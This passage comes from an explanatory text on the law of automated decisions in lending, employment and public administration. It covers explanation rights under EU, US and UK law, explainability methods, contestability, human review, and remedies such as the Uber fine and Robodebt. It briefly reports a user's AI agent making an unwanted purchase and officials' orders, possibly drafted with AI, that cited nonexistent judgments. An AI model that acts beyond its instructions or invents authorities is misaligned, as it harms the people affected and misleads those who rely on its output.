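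Article 86's start date is not entirely clear. The AI Act set it at 2 August 2026. In 2026, EU lawmakers agreed to postpone the main rules on high-risk systems of this kind until 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those rules, so on a literal reading it already applies. But the postponed rules include the article that determines which systems are high-risk, and a lender could argue that the right in Article 86 covers no systems until that article takes effect.

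Article 22 of the GDPR may also change under the Digital Omnibus, a package the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to simplify EU digital law. The proposal would replace the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with a list of conditions under which organisations may make them. These conditions would be the three existing exceptions, but a company could treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. A lender, for example, would no longer have to explain why its employees could not assess an application. Applicants would therefore lose some protection against automated refusals, though lenders would still have to explain the logic behind them. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced on 21 October that the member states had agreed their position on the package. The package cannot become law until the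 Council and the European Parliament agree on a text.

### American notices of refusal

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires creditors to give reasons for turning down an application, whether a person or software assessed it. The creditor normally has 30 days to send a notice that either states the reasons or tells the applicant that she can request them.

Regulation B, which implements the act, requires the statement to be specific and to give the principal reasons. A creditor may not simply say that the applicant failed to reach the qualifying score or did not meet its internal standards. According to the official commentary on the regulation, the reasons must be factors the creditor actually considered, and listing more than four is unlikely to help the applicant. But the creditor can give a reason such as "length of employment" without explaining how or why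 it counted against the applicant.

The commentary also offers two ways of choosing the main reasons from a scoring system. The creditor can look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of all applicants, or below the average of those who only just passed. For a simple points formula, this is the same calculation as SHAP with two different reference groups. The invented applicant scored 16 and needed 20. Suppose those who just passed had an average income of 3.2, a debt ratio of 0.4 and 10 months in the job, which gives a score of 21:

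| Comparison group | Income | Debt ratio | Months in job |
|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants (3.5, 0.3, 48) | −5 | −8 | −18 |
| Applicants who just passed (3.2, 0.4, 10) | −2 | −4 | +1 |

With the first method, the main reason is her time in the job. With the second, time in the job is not a reason, and the notice would list her debts and income. The lender may use either method, but only the first notice gives her a chance to discover that her file lists 12 months in the job instead of 120.

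The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency that administers the regulation, issued guidance in 2022 and 2023 on applying these rules to complex models. It told creditors that having a model too complicated to understand did not excuse vague reasons. The bureau withdrew this guidance in May 2025, along with dozens of other documents. The act and the regulation did not change, so lenders must still give specific reasons, but they have less official advice on how to get those reasons from a model they cannot interpret.

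Two states will add rules on 1 January 2027. Colorado's SB 26-189 requires companies to describe an adverse decision and the automated system's role in it in plain language. This is closer to Article 86 than to the federal notice, since an applicant can learn that a model was involved without learning which factors counted against her. California's rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making in areas such as housing, work and lending. People will be able to ask about the system's logic and how the business used its output. However, California's privacy law exempts personal information that federal financial privacy law already covers, so California's rules will do more for rejected tenants and job applicants than for most people denied a bank loan.

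### The British version

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since relaxed its rules on automated decisions. On 5 February 2026, Articles 22A to 22D replaced Article 22. Rijo explains that organisations may now make significant decisions by software alone if they provide safeguards, with stricter limits for sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. A British lender, for example, no longer has to fit its decision into one of three exceptions.

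The safeguards include giving people information about the decision, letting them comment on it and contest it, and providing human intervention on request. People can still ask for meaningful information about the logic behind the decision. British courts do not have to follow the SCHUFA or Dun & Bradstreet rulings, because both came after the UK left the EU, but they may take the rulings into account. Until they do, a British applicant cannot be sure that a credit agency owes her an explanation of its score, or that the explanation must describe the procedure actually applied.

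### One refusal, two letters

The same invented refusal shows how much the American and European rules differ in practice. The lender's software turned the applicant down by itself, and her file contains the wrong number of months. An American lender that compared her with all applicants could send this:

> We are unable to approve your loan. The principal reasons are your length of employment and your debts in relation to your income.

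It would also name the federal agency that supervises it and include a standard notice about discrimination. If it had relied on a credit report, another federal law would require it to name the credit agency and tell her she could get a free copy of the report and dispute any errors. The letter does not have to state the 12 months, the score or the threshold.

Under the GDPR, the applicant would normally have to ask, and the lender would have a month to reply. This answer would probably be sufficient:

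> Our software refused your application without human involvement. It used your monthly income (3,000), the share of your income that goes on debts (50%) and the time you have spent in your job (12 months). A higher income or a longer time in the job raises your score, and more debt lowers it. You scored 16 and needed 20. We would have approved you if you had been in your job for 20 months, with the same income and debts.

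The lender would also have to tell her about her rights to correct her data and complain to the data protection authority. She would see at once that the figure was wrong. The CJEU does not prescribe this wording, and a lender could instead give a counterfactual about income. It would still have to make clear that it had used her time in the job, and she could get the figure by asking for her data.

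One advantage of the American letter is that applicants receive it without asking. Many people never ask, so a short notice that reaches everyone may expose more mistakes than a detailed explanation that few people know about. The Consumer Credit Directive brings the EU closer to this by requiring lenders to tell applicants that they were refused and that automated processing was used, though applicants must still request the explanation.

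Neither letter has to justify the decision. The lender can truthfully state that the threshold is 20 without showing that people who score 16 are bad risks, or that a month in a job deserves half a point. The GDPR requires controllers to be able to show that they process data lawfully and fairly, but an authority is much better placed than an applicant to check whether they do.

These laws also do little for someone whose own AI agent makes a mistake. The columnist whose agent bought the eggs was not refused credit, and an unwanted grocery order is unlikely to count as a decision with significant effects. A European user could ask the provider for the personal data in the agent's execution log. The data might show what the agent did, but Article 15(1)(h) would probably not oblige the provider to explain why the agent did it.

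### Whether explanation methods meet the legal standard

A lender with a complex model needs a method for producing the reasons, and none of these laws names one. Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, scored ten common methods against three sets of duties in the AI Act. For Article 86, they proceeded as follows:

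1. A legal expert translated the article into properties that an explanation should have. It should include only factors that influenced the result and omit none that did. It should also be stable, reasonably hard to manipulate, and short.
2. The researchers gave each method a score from 1 to 5 for each property, based on published studies. ChatGPT drafted the scores, and the researchers changed every one of them after reviewing the literature.
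3. They divided the scores by five and averaged them within three groups: faithfulness, robustness and complexity. Resistance to manipulation counted half as much as stability, because they considered it only partly required.
4. They averaged the three groups to get a result between 0 and 1.

SHAP scored highest at 0.80, followed by Anchors at 0.68 and RuleSHAP, which uses SHAP to build if-then rules, at 0.67. The table applies the formula to the published scores to show where the differences come from, and includes two methods outside the top three. A higher brevity figure means the explanation uses fewer factors.

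| Method | Faithfulness | Robustness | Brevity | Article 86 result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Anchors | 0.70 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| RuleSHAP | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| DiCE (counterfactuals) | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| LIME | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

The ranking did not change when the researchers varied the legal weights by up to 0.2. SHAP's scores for faithfulness are more doubtful than the weights. The researchers gave it full marks because they think exact Shapley values deserve them, but they acknowledge that the approximations used in some SHAP software can be less faithful. If SHAP scored 3 instead of 5 on both measures of faithfulness, its result would fall to 0.67, just below Anchors. The scoring also ignores the choice of reference group.

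The ranking is less informative about the GDPR. Counterfactual methods lose points because repeated runs can suggest different changes, but the only kind of explanation the CJEU specifically mentioned is a statement of how different data would have changed the result. None of the properties measures whether an applicant could use the explanation to find an error or contest the decision, which is the main purpose the court gave for the right. Sovrano and colleagues warn that a high score does not prove compliance. Their ranking is best treated as a shortlist of methods for engineers.

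Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues were more pessimistic in *How should AI decisions be explained?* (2024), which examined several areas of European law, including data protection and product liability. They found that each area requires explanations to have different properties, and that current methods do not fully provide them. The methods are weakest at showing that an explanation is correct and at estimating how confident one can be in it. This is a problem under the CJEU's requirement to explain the procedure actually applied, because a lender that cannot tell whether its explanation is correct cannot promise an applicant that it is true.

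## Challenging and reviewing a decision

An applicant may spot a mistake in her refusal letter, such as "12 months" in her job when she has been there for ten years. The refusal still stands until someone with the power to change it, such as a manager at the lender, an ombudsman or a court, reviews her case. The reviewer has to check whether the facts were right, whether the rule was lawful, and whether the lender applied it correctly and followed the required procedure.

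| Check | Evidence the forum needs | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | The data as the lender held it, and proof of the true facts | The file lists 12 months in the job instead of 120 |
| Lawfulness of the rule | The policy, target and threshold, the reasons for them, and results for different groups | The model uses postcode as a stand-in for ethnic origin |
| Application of the rule | The model version and the calculation, or a way to rerun it | The software counts one debt twice |
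| Procedure | Dated records of notices, replies and any human involvement | Nobody read the applicant's letter |

The applicant has her employment contract, but the lender holds nearly everything else in the table, so a forum that cannot demand the lender's records can check very little. The failures also need different corrections. The lender can correct a wrong entry and rerun the model, but a rerun will produce the same refusal if the rule itself is unlawful.

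One decision can fail several checks. In an Indian tax case that Bar and Bench reported, an officer recorded that a supplier had not replied, although the supplier had sent a detailed response. The officer also cited three nonexistent precedents to justify adding ₹22.66 crore (about 227 million rupees) to a company's income. The tax department's lawyer conceded both points, and the court found a fundamental violation of natural justice, the principle that public bodies must give people a fair hearing.

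### Grounds for a challenge

Huang and Grote define contestability by whether the information a person receives gives her a basis for demanding that the organisation revoke the decision, which can mean reviewing it, correcting it or running it again. Their definition uses the "triggering standard", under which information that shows a serious possibility of error should start a review. The higher "overturn standard" requires enough evidence to reverse the decision. The applicant would meet the triggering standard by pointing to the 12 months in her file, and her employment contract should meet the overturn standard.

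The lower standard makes sense as a first step because the person bringing the challenge cannot see most of the evidence. It also makes some inconclusive evidence useful. For example, if 30 out of 100 equally good models would have approved the applicant, that is a good reason to examine the refusal, even though it is weak grounds for reversing it.

A counterfactual explanation sometimes provides such grounds, depending on what went wrong:

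| What went wrong | Would a counterfactual reveal it? |
|---|---|
| A wrong or outdated entry | Only if it concerns that entry and gives a figure the person can compare with her own |
| A wrong calculation | Only if it gives the calculated figure, and even then it does not locate the mistake |
| Discrimination | Only if it changes the right characteristic or combination of characteristics |
| A general pattern that does not fit this person | It can reveal the pattern, but she has to know why it does not fit |
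| A relevant fact the model never considers | No, because the model has no input for it |
| A badly chosen target | No, although it may raise suspicion |

Aisha, whose bank refused her a mortgage because of a wrong debt-to-income ratio, could belong in either of the first two rows. Suppose she earns 4,000 a month and pays 1,200 towards debts, a ratio of 0.30, and the bank's limit is 0.40. The software counts her car loan of 600 twice and gets 1,800 / 4,000 = 0.45. If the bank tells her she needed a ratio below 0.40, she will know something is wrong. Asking her to confirm her data, as Huang and Grote recommend, would catch a mistyped income. But her recorded income and debts are correct, so the bank would also have to show her the ratio it calculated.

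Huang and Grote illustrate discrimination with an imagined job applicant, Kenji, who is rejected. The smallest change that would have got him the job is another year of experience, but he would also have got it if he were white. They argue that he may rely on the second fact even though the employer's software would report the first. They are right, because the software's measure of a "small" change has nothing to do with what an employer may lawfully consider. The test is less useful if the model has no entry for race and relies on postcodes that correlate with it. Kenji would then have no race entry to change, and would have to think of changing his postcode.

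A model can also apply a generally sound pattern to someone it doesn't fit. Suppose a hospital's model predicts that Yaojun, a vegan, is at high risk of chronic fatigue, and a counterfactual shows that the prediction would change if he weren't vegan. Vegan diets often contain less iron, and a lack of iron can cause fatigue. But Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave patients with too much iron. He therefore has a good argument that the pattern doesn't apply to him, but he needs to know all this to make it.

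Freiesleben and colleagues discuss a related case in which a student is accused of cheating and has drafts, handwritten notes or a version history showing that she wrote the text herself. They call this "overruling evidence" and consider it the strongest ground for reversal, because it bears on whether she cheated and not just on what can be inferred from her recorded data. The drafts would not appear in any counterfactual if the detection software analyzes only the finished text.

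Huang and Grote treat badly chosen targets as a matter of justification, because such a mistake affects everyone the model assesses. One of their examples is predicting individual students' grades from their school's past results. A student might become suspicious if she learned that she would have got a better grade at another school. But to show that the target or the method was wrong, she would need to know what the grades were supposed to measure and how well the predictions matched it across many students.

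### A limited number of questions

No single counterfactual covers all these possibilities, and the organisation has an interest in choosing a harmless one. Huang and Grote therefore propose that people choose which details to change and query the model several times. Behm, the job applicant with bipolar disorder, could have asked whether a better personality test result would have got him an interview, and then whether being of a different race would have.

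The applicant whose file shows the wrong number of months in her job could detect the error with one query. She would enter her correct data, including the 120 months, and the result would be an approval. If the query tool runs the same model that refused her, some entry in her file must be wrong, and she doesn't need to guess which one to run the query. A query would not have helped Aisha, because the tool would also have counted her car loan twice.

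Huang and Grote would limit the number of queries because the answers could let someone reconstruct the model or infer sensitive information. Someone who knows that the invented formula adds up weighted inputs could recover it with four queries, first setting all three inputs to zero and then setting each in turn to one while the others stay at zero. The scores would be 0, 10, −40 and 0.5, which give the whole formula. Answering only "approved" or "refused" would reveal much less, but an applicant would also learn less about how close she came. People could also get around a per-person limit by pooling their answers, since fifty applicants with five queries each can collect 250.

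People with only a few queries have to decide how to use them. Huang and Grote suggest testing the most plausible explanations first or spreading the queries across different kinds of information, such as finances and demographics. Either way, people may not realise which facts about themselves matter. Huang and Grote compare this to a patient who cannot think of anything that might explain a headache until a doctor asks the right questions. They propose a case worker who knows the field and has seen earlier challenges, and who might advise Yaojun to ask about his medical condition.

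Case workers cost money, and Huang and Grote do not say how much spending on them is tolerable. They also acknowledge that people can use what they learn to game the model, and that privileged people are better placed to do so. These are reasons to match the number of queries and the amount of help to the stakes, but weak reasons to refuse someone a single query with her own correct data.

### What makes human review meaningful

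Yaojun's diagnosis and the student's drafts are useful only if somebody can take them into account, and often that has to be a person. Putting a person in charge does not guarantee that this will happen. The 2026 book *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* treats oversight as a problem of organisational design first and interface design second, and lists conditions that reviewers need. They must know that they may overrule the system, and their training should include cases in which it was wrong. They need to see how confident the system was, what drove its result and what its limits are. Overruling it must also not harm their careers, as it might if their employer measures them by how many cases they close.

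The UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) draft guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), explains when a decision counts as solely automated under the UK's new rules. Chambers and Partners' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* summarises the test for employers: a person must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect and have the authority to change the outcome. A manager who receives a list of candidates the software has already rejected would fail that test.

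Many organisations seem to lack effective human oversight of automated decisions. A&O Shearman's *ICO Publishes Guidance Regarding Regulatory Expectations* (2026) reports that the ICO spoke to more than 30 employers about recruitment software and found that they often relied on it without such oversight. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) also mentions evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently. In the EU, lawmakers have postponed some of the AI Act's rules, including the duty of human oversight for high-risk systems.

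Experimental evidence is mixed on whether reviewers show automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's advice. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used paid online participants who had no stake in the task. The bias was much weaker or absent when experts did something close to their real work. This is encouraging for appeals that experienced staff handle with enough time, but less so for appeals handled by contractors paid by the case.

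People also disregard advice they should follow. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, reports an experiment by Green and Chen in which algorithmic advice made people's predictions more accurate, but they did worse than the algorithm alone. In one field study, judges followed a risk assessment tool's recommendations 70% of the time. In sentencing, Stevenson and Doleac found that the offender's race helped predict when judges would depart from the advice, with longer sentences for Black offenders. Another study found a group of judges who outperformed the algorithm, so a general rule to follow it would have made their decisions worse.

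The number of times a reviewer overrules the system is a poor measure of how well review corrects errors. Suppose 10 out of 100 refusals are wrong. A reviewer who reverses those 10 leaves no errors, while one who reverses 10 at random will on average reverse one wrong refusal and nine correct ones, leaving nine wrong refusals and nine wrong approvals. Both have overruled the system in 10% of cases. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites a finding by Sele and Chugunova that people monitoring a system were less likely to intervene when its recommendations were least accurate.

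Explanations do not reliably solve this. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), 48 participants made parole decisions with an AI's help. They agreed with it 58.9% of the time without explanations of its fairness and 56.6% of the time with them, a difference that could easily be chance. These figures count agreement with both correct and incorrect advice. To test its reviewers, an organisation should slip cases with known mistakes into their work and count how many mistakes they catch and how many correct decisions they wrongly change.

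Most of these studies concern people who use advice to make a first decision. A reviewer handling a challenge has an advantage, because the person affected can point to the problem. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) argues that debates about oversight focus too much on the official's judgement and too little on whether the affected person can understand and question the decision. Even a careful reviewer would probably see nothing wrong with Yaojun's prediction without hearing from him.

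### Scores that teachers could not check

In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District*, the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas (2017) considered what happens when nobody involved in challenging a decision can check the evidence behind it. From 2011, the district rated teachers partly by how much their students' test results improved compared with the state average. A private company, SAS, calculated these improvement scores with secret software. In 2012, the district made low scores a reason not to renew a teacher's contract and set a goal of keeping no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective.

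The district gave teachers a general description of the method, but it did not audit the scores and admitted that teachers could not reproduce them. The teachers' expert could not reproduce them either, despite having much more access to the code than a teacher would. Small errors could matter, since a score of −2.01 put a teacher in the lowest category and −1.99 did not. Even after finding a mistake, the district would not recalculate an individual teacher's score, because it would have had to pay for a new analysis of the whole district, which might have changed other teachers' scores.

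The court relied on a 1982 case about two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs after a laboratory found traces of cocaine in their urine. The samples had been destroyed, so the controllers could not have them retested. An appeals court overturned the dismissals, finding that a description of the laboratory's general methods was no substitute for the samples. The Houston court agreed with the teachers that they also needed a chance to test their own scores. It did not order SAS to reveal its software. If a public body's secret algorithm is incompatible with due process, the court wrote, the remedy is to "overturn the policy, while leaving the trade secrets intact".

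The teachers also argued that the scores were a poor measure of good teaching. The court rejected that claim because the constitution lets governments use "blunt tools" as long as they are rationally connected to a legitimate aim. In terms of the four checks, the teachers could insist on a way to verify that the district had applied its rule correctly, but could not get the court to strike down the rule for being inaccurate. The court refused to dismiss the procedural claim before trial, but the district settled five months later, so there was no final ruling on it.

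### Judgments that did not exist

A reason that refers to public documents is much easier to check. On 11 August 2026, a customs commissioner in Mumbai issued an order against the company Quanta Logistics, citing two Supreme Court judgments. The company could not find either judgment in any database and asked for copies, but the customs department did not supply them. Joshi (2026) reports in *Bombay High Court quashes Customs order* that the company argued the commissioner had used AI without independent thought. The department agreed to drop the order, and the High Court quashed it on 30 October.

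Because both sides consented, the court did not have to decide whether the complaint was true. Kerry Thornhill notes in *A reason anyone can check is easy to contest* (2026) that the order does not record that the judges checked the citations or that the department admitted using AI. The court sent the case back to the commissioner's office, gave the office eight weeks to finish, and did not specify whether a different person had to decide.

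The Supreme Court of India had gone further on 2 September in *Vijay Ghanshyam Gadiya vs Union Of India* (2026). A customs officer had fined a man about 4.25 billion rupees for declaring natural diamonds as lab-grown. The judges looked up the authorities the officer had cited and found that some did not exist and others did not support the points they were cited for. They set the penalty aside and sent the case to a different officer of the same rank. They quoted an earlier ruling that a decision relying on invented precedents is "no decision in the eyes of the law", whether or not the precedents affected the result.

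That rule is strict, since it would overturn even a penalty the man deserved. But it spares him from having to prove the officer's actual reasons, which he could hardly do. It also gives officials a strong reason to read what they cite.

Thornhill imagines a customs order that rests on an unexplained risk score instead. The importer could not look up the score, and could challenge it only if the department had kept the data and had someone with the authority to rerun the calculation. Officials therefore have an incentive to cite secret scores, which are harder to challenge than public judgments. The Houston approach removes this incentive, at least for public bodies, by preventing them from relying on a score that the affected person cannot test.

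### What appeals miss

Even a good appeals process reaches only the people who use it. Suppose a lender refuses 10,000 people in a year, 800 of them wrongly. If 5% of those 800 appeal, a reviewer sees 40 wrongful refusals. If she corrects 60% of them, 24 people get the right decision, which is 3% of those wrongly refused.

A perfect reviewer would raise the number of successful appeals only from 24 to 40. Doubling the share of people who appeal would raise it to 48 without any improvement in reviewing, so a lender that wants to correct more mistakes might do better to make appealing easier. The lender could also underestimate its error rate, because 24 successful appeals out of 10,000 refusals suggest a rate of 0.24%, when the true rate is 8%.

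An audit can find mistakes without waiting for anyone to complain. If an auditor checks 500 randomly chosen refusals and recognises every mistake, she will find about 40 wrongful ones, as many as the appeals uncovered. But because the sample is random, she can also estimate that between 6% and 10% of all refusals are wrong. She can look for common causes too. If half the mistakes come from a data supplier that mixes up people with the same name, the lender can fix the records, rerun the refusals and correct up to 400 decisions.

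An auditor still cannot recognise every mistake. She cannot know about Yaojun's thalassemia or the student's drafts unless they are on file, and checking each refusal against the lender's policy will not reveal whether the policy itself is wrong. Individual appeals remain necessary for facts that only the affected person knows.

Collective complaints can deal with a fault that affects many people, and they let people share the cost of lawyers and experts. In Houston, the teachers' union and a handful of teachers brought the case, and the settlement covered everyone. According to the union's press release, reproduced in *Good News VAM Is Dead in Houston* (Ravitch, 2017), the district agreed not to dismiss teachers over their value-added scores as long as teachers could not independently test or challenge those scores. The national union, AFT, adds that the district agreed to set up a panel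 with teachers to discuss how it appraises them, and to pay $237,000 towards legal costs. An appeal over one teacher's score would probably not have achieved any of this.

The British reforms make these limits more important. The ICO, quoted in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance* (2026), says the reforms turn "a prohibition with exceptions" into "a right of challenge with safeguards". A right of challenge mostly helps those who use it, whereas a prohibition, if enforced, also protects people who never complain.

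### Explanations that reduce appeals

Explanations can make people less willing to appeal. Researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 British adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a November 2026 press release from ResponseSource, gives the results on a seven-point scale. The average intention to appeal was 5.26 among participants who received no explanation, 4.46 among those told how the AI worked, and 4.33 among those told how it had reached its recommendation. Participants' confidence that the process was reliable rose from 2.82 to 4.22.

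The researchers attribute the increase in trust mainly to people feeling respected, which accounted for 61% to 72% of the link between explanations and trust. People who lose a case deserve respect, and a court that explains its ruling may spare some of them a hopeless and expensive appeal. Fewer appeals benefit everyone if the explanation helps people see that the ruling was right.

In a study where explanations of an imaginary ruling reduced participants' intention to appeal, the participants could not tell whether the ruling was right. The study therefore cannot show whether explanations discourage unfounded appeals or justified ones. A general explanation of how an AI works, with nothing about the facts of the person's case, reduced the intention to appeal almost as much as a more specific one. This suggests that people may accept a decision because someone explained it politely, even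 if they learned nothing that would help them judge it.

In the lending example, if a reassuring letter lowered the appeal rate from 5% to 4%, the reviewer would see 32 wrongful refusals instead of 40 and correct about 19 instead of 24. The lender would see fewer complaints and more satisfied customers, and could easily conclude that its decisions had improved. It would have an incentive to keep sending the letter whether or not the letter was true.

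A follow-up experiment could separate the benefit of an explanation from its danger. Half the participants would receive a decision containing a mistake they could discover, such as a wrong date or somebody else's debt, and the other half would receive a correct one. A good explanation should make the first group more likely to appeal and the second group less likely. Lenders could run a similar test on their own letters before sending them to real applicants.

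## Remedies and penalties

If a reviewer finds that a lender refused an applicant because of a stranger's late payments, the applicant should get her loan and compensation for whatever the refusal cost her. The lender also has to stop its data supplier from mixing people up, or it will soon refuse someone else with a common name. Lenders also need a reason to check their files before anyone complains, because checking costs them money and the errors mostly harm other people.

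Most measures repair only part of the harm from a wrong decision. Reversal replaces the decision, restitution returns what the organisation took, and compensation covers other losses, such as the higher interest that an applicant refused a loan paid elsewhere.

| Measure | Puts the person right | Corrects the system | Gives the principal a reason to take care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversal | Yes, from then on | No | Hardly |
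| Restitution | Returns what the principal took | No | Hardly |
| Compensation | Covers further losses | No | Yes, if enough people claim |
| Retraining or withdrawing the model | No | Yes, if the model was at fault | Somewhat, because it is expensive |
| Fine | No, the state keeps the money | Not directly | Yes, if it is likely and large enough |
| Ban | No | Stops the harm | Yes, through lost business |

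Restitution is a weak incentive because it only takes back what the principal should never have had. A company that wrongly collects €1 million and refunds the €50,000 that people manage to reclaim keeps €950,000.

A regulator can ban the use of a system without compensating the people it harmed. In December 2023, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection law, announced a settlement that barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid for five years from using facial recognition for surveillance. The commission alleged that the chain's software had wrongly matched customers to pictures of suspected shoplifters, and that staff had followed, searched or accused some of them. Rite Aid also had to delete the pictures and any models built from them, but the settlement gave the customers no money.

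### Uber's automatic deactivations

Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software monitored how its European drivers behaved and how passengers rated them. It suspended drivers for low ratings and for signs of fraud, such as seeming to take unnecessary detours or to accept trips they did not intend to complete. According to the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), the software permanently closed a driver's account if the ratings stayed low. Drivers earned nothing through Uber while their accounts were blocked.

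The case began in France with a complaint by the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organisation, on behalf of 171 drivers. *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from the French data protection authority (CNIL), dates the complaint to 2020. According to Clavey (2026), in *Uber : 825 millions d'euros d'amende pour la suspension automatique de chauffeurs*, the Ligue alleged that Uber sent drivers identical automatic messages. The Dutch data protection authority (AP) took over because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. The same complaint had already led to a €10 million fine in 2023 for failing to inform drivers and a €290 million fine in 2024 for sending their data to the United States.

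On 21 August 2026, the AP announced a further fine of €824,990,000 against Uber. The European Data Protection Board's summary, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, lists two violations. Uber had made solely automated decisions with serious effects, which Article 22 of the GDPR prohibits, and had not told drivers enough about them. The AP's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said, "These decisions should have been looked at first by a human being."

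Uber appealed, and by October no court had ruled. Its main replies, reported in Sterling's *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, were that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, that it had never automated permanent deactivations, and that the fine was disproportionate because few drivers were affected. In 2021, it deactivated 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings. Uber also said it had discontinued these policies years ago, according to ABC News' *Uber fined nearly $1B by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions of accounts* (2026). The regulator, the AP, agrees that the violations have stopped.

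Good records should settle the factual dispute over permanent deactivations. If employees reviewed those cases, Uber should have an entry for each one showing who looked at it, when, and what they could see.

Whether the fine is proportionate is harder to judge. It comes to about €6.5 million for each of the 126 drivers, but that count covers only one year out of five and leaves out every temporary suspension. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) notes that the AP has not published its own count. The GDPR ties the maximum fine to a company's turnover, not to the number of people harmed. PPC Land puts Uber's 2025 turnover at about €44.5 billion, which makes the fine 1.85% of turnover, against a maximum of 4%. A penalty meant to influence a company that size has to be large, even if the company harmed few people.

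None of the fine goes to the drivers. PersonalData.io, a Swiss group that helped them obtain their data, is preparing a class action for compensation. Article 82 of the GDPR entitles people to compensation for harm caused by a breach, and the company avoids liability only if it proves that it was not responsible. A driver who lost ten days' work over a false suspicion of fraud has a fairly simple claim, but one who lost an account over persistently low ratings may face the objection that a human reviewer would have closed it too. The lack of human review would still be a breach, but the driver might struggle to show that it caused the loss.

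### Repaying people after a mass error

Robodebt, the Australian scheme that averaged people's yearly income to find overpaid benefits, ran from 2015 to 2019. *Robodebt referrals will not be pursued by federal corruption watchdog* (SBS News) reports that the government wrongly took A$721 million from around 400,000 people. The total it demanded was higher because many people had not paid. In *Robodebt architects get away scot-free; dodgy welfare compliance and debt recovery continues* (Australian Greens), a senator puts the total demanded at about A$1.73 billion, from more than 430,000 people.

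The averaging was a simple calculation, so the government could use its own records to identify the debts it had calculated that way and return the money. Compensation was harder and took much longer. A class action produced a A$112 million settlement in 2021, before a royal commission, a public inquiry with the power to compel evidence, had uncovered more about the scheme. Lawyers then reopened the matter. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that a federal judge approved another A$548.5 million on 23 June 2026. Of this, A$475 million is for about 125,000 claimants, an average of A$3,800 each. The inquiry therefore had practical value for claimants, who got several times as much money after it as before.

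The government plans to pay the compensation before the end of 2026, up to eleven years after the first false debts. According to AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*, the government also proposed a law to exempt the payments from tax and income tests. Without the exemption, people still on benefits might have lost part of their compensation to another deduction. Parliament passed the law in September, a week after it was introduced, according to OPAX's *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026* (2026). The company that financed the case is still contesting its share of the money in an appeal, Caulfield (2026) reports in *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout*.

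Few officials were personally penalised over robodebt. A taskforce examined sixteen current and former public servants (APSC, *Statement by the Australian Public Service Commissioner*). It found that twelve had broken the code of conduct a total of 97 times, but only the four who still worked in the public service were sanctioned (SBS News, *Human services officials breached code of conduct over robodebt, taskforce finds*). Two former heads of the responsible department accounted for 25 of the breaches. ACOSS, a welfare organisation, notes that the commissioner could not punish them because they had left. They have to disclose the findings only if they apply to work for the public service again.

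The royal commission also referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC). The NACC declined to investigate in June 2024 (NACC, *Operation Myrtleford additional information*). An inspector then found that the NACC's head had mishandled a conflict of interest in that decision. The NACC began investigating in April 2025 and published the result in March 2026. NACC (2026) found that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct: Mark Withnell had intentionally misled officials who were preparing the proposal for cabinet in 2015, and Serena Wilson had intentionally misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman in 2017.

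Neither will be prosecuted on the basis of this investigation. NACC's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* explains that key admissions made to the investigators are not admissible in a criminal trial, and that the remaining evidence was not strong enough. Such rules exist because it would be unfair to force people to answer questions and then convict them with their own answers. But a forum that can compel an account may have to give up some of its power to punish. In this case the public still learned who had misled whom, which is valuable.

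The damage in the Dutch childcare benefits affair came from a harsh repayment rule as well as a model. The tax authority paid parents childcare benefit in advance and checked afterwards whether they had paid their own share of the costs. If a parent could not prove part of that share, the authority often reclaimed the whole year's benefit. Someone who had received €10,000 and could not document a payment of €200 might have to repay it all. From 2013, the authority also used a self-learning model to select claims for staff to examine. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) found that the model treated not having Dutch nationality as a sign of risk, and that staff were not told why a claim had scored highly.

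Parents could appeal, but for years the courts accepted the all-or-nothing rule. The Council of State, the highest administrative court in such cases, did not abandon it until October 2019. Withdrawing the model earlier would have changed which parents the authority investigated, but it would not have helped those who were still investigated.

In December 2020, after a parliamentary committee condemned the affair in *Unprecedented Injustice*, the government promised every affected parent at least €30,000, whatever their losses. Parents with larger losses could apply for more, and the government later took over many parents' debts. By 2025, nearly 70,000 people had applied and the authority had recognised more than 40,000 as victims. Many were still waiting for a decision on their further losses.

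The Dutch cabinet resigned in January 2021, two months before an election, and Mark Rutte stayed on as prime minister after the election. Prosecutors declined to open a criminal case the same month. In 2021 the Dutch data protection authority (AP) fined the tax authority €2.75 million for discriminatory use of nationality data, which the tax authority paid to the state with taxpayers' money.

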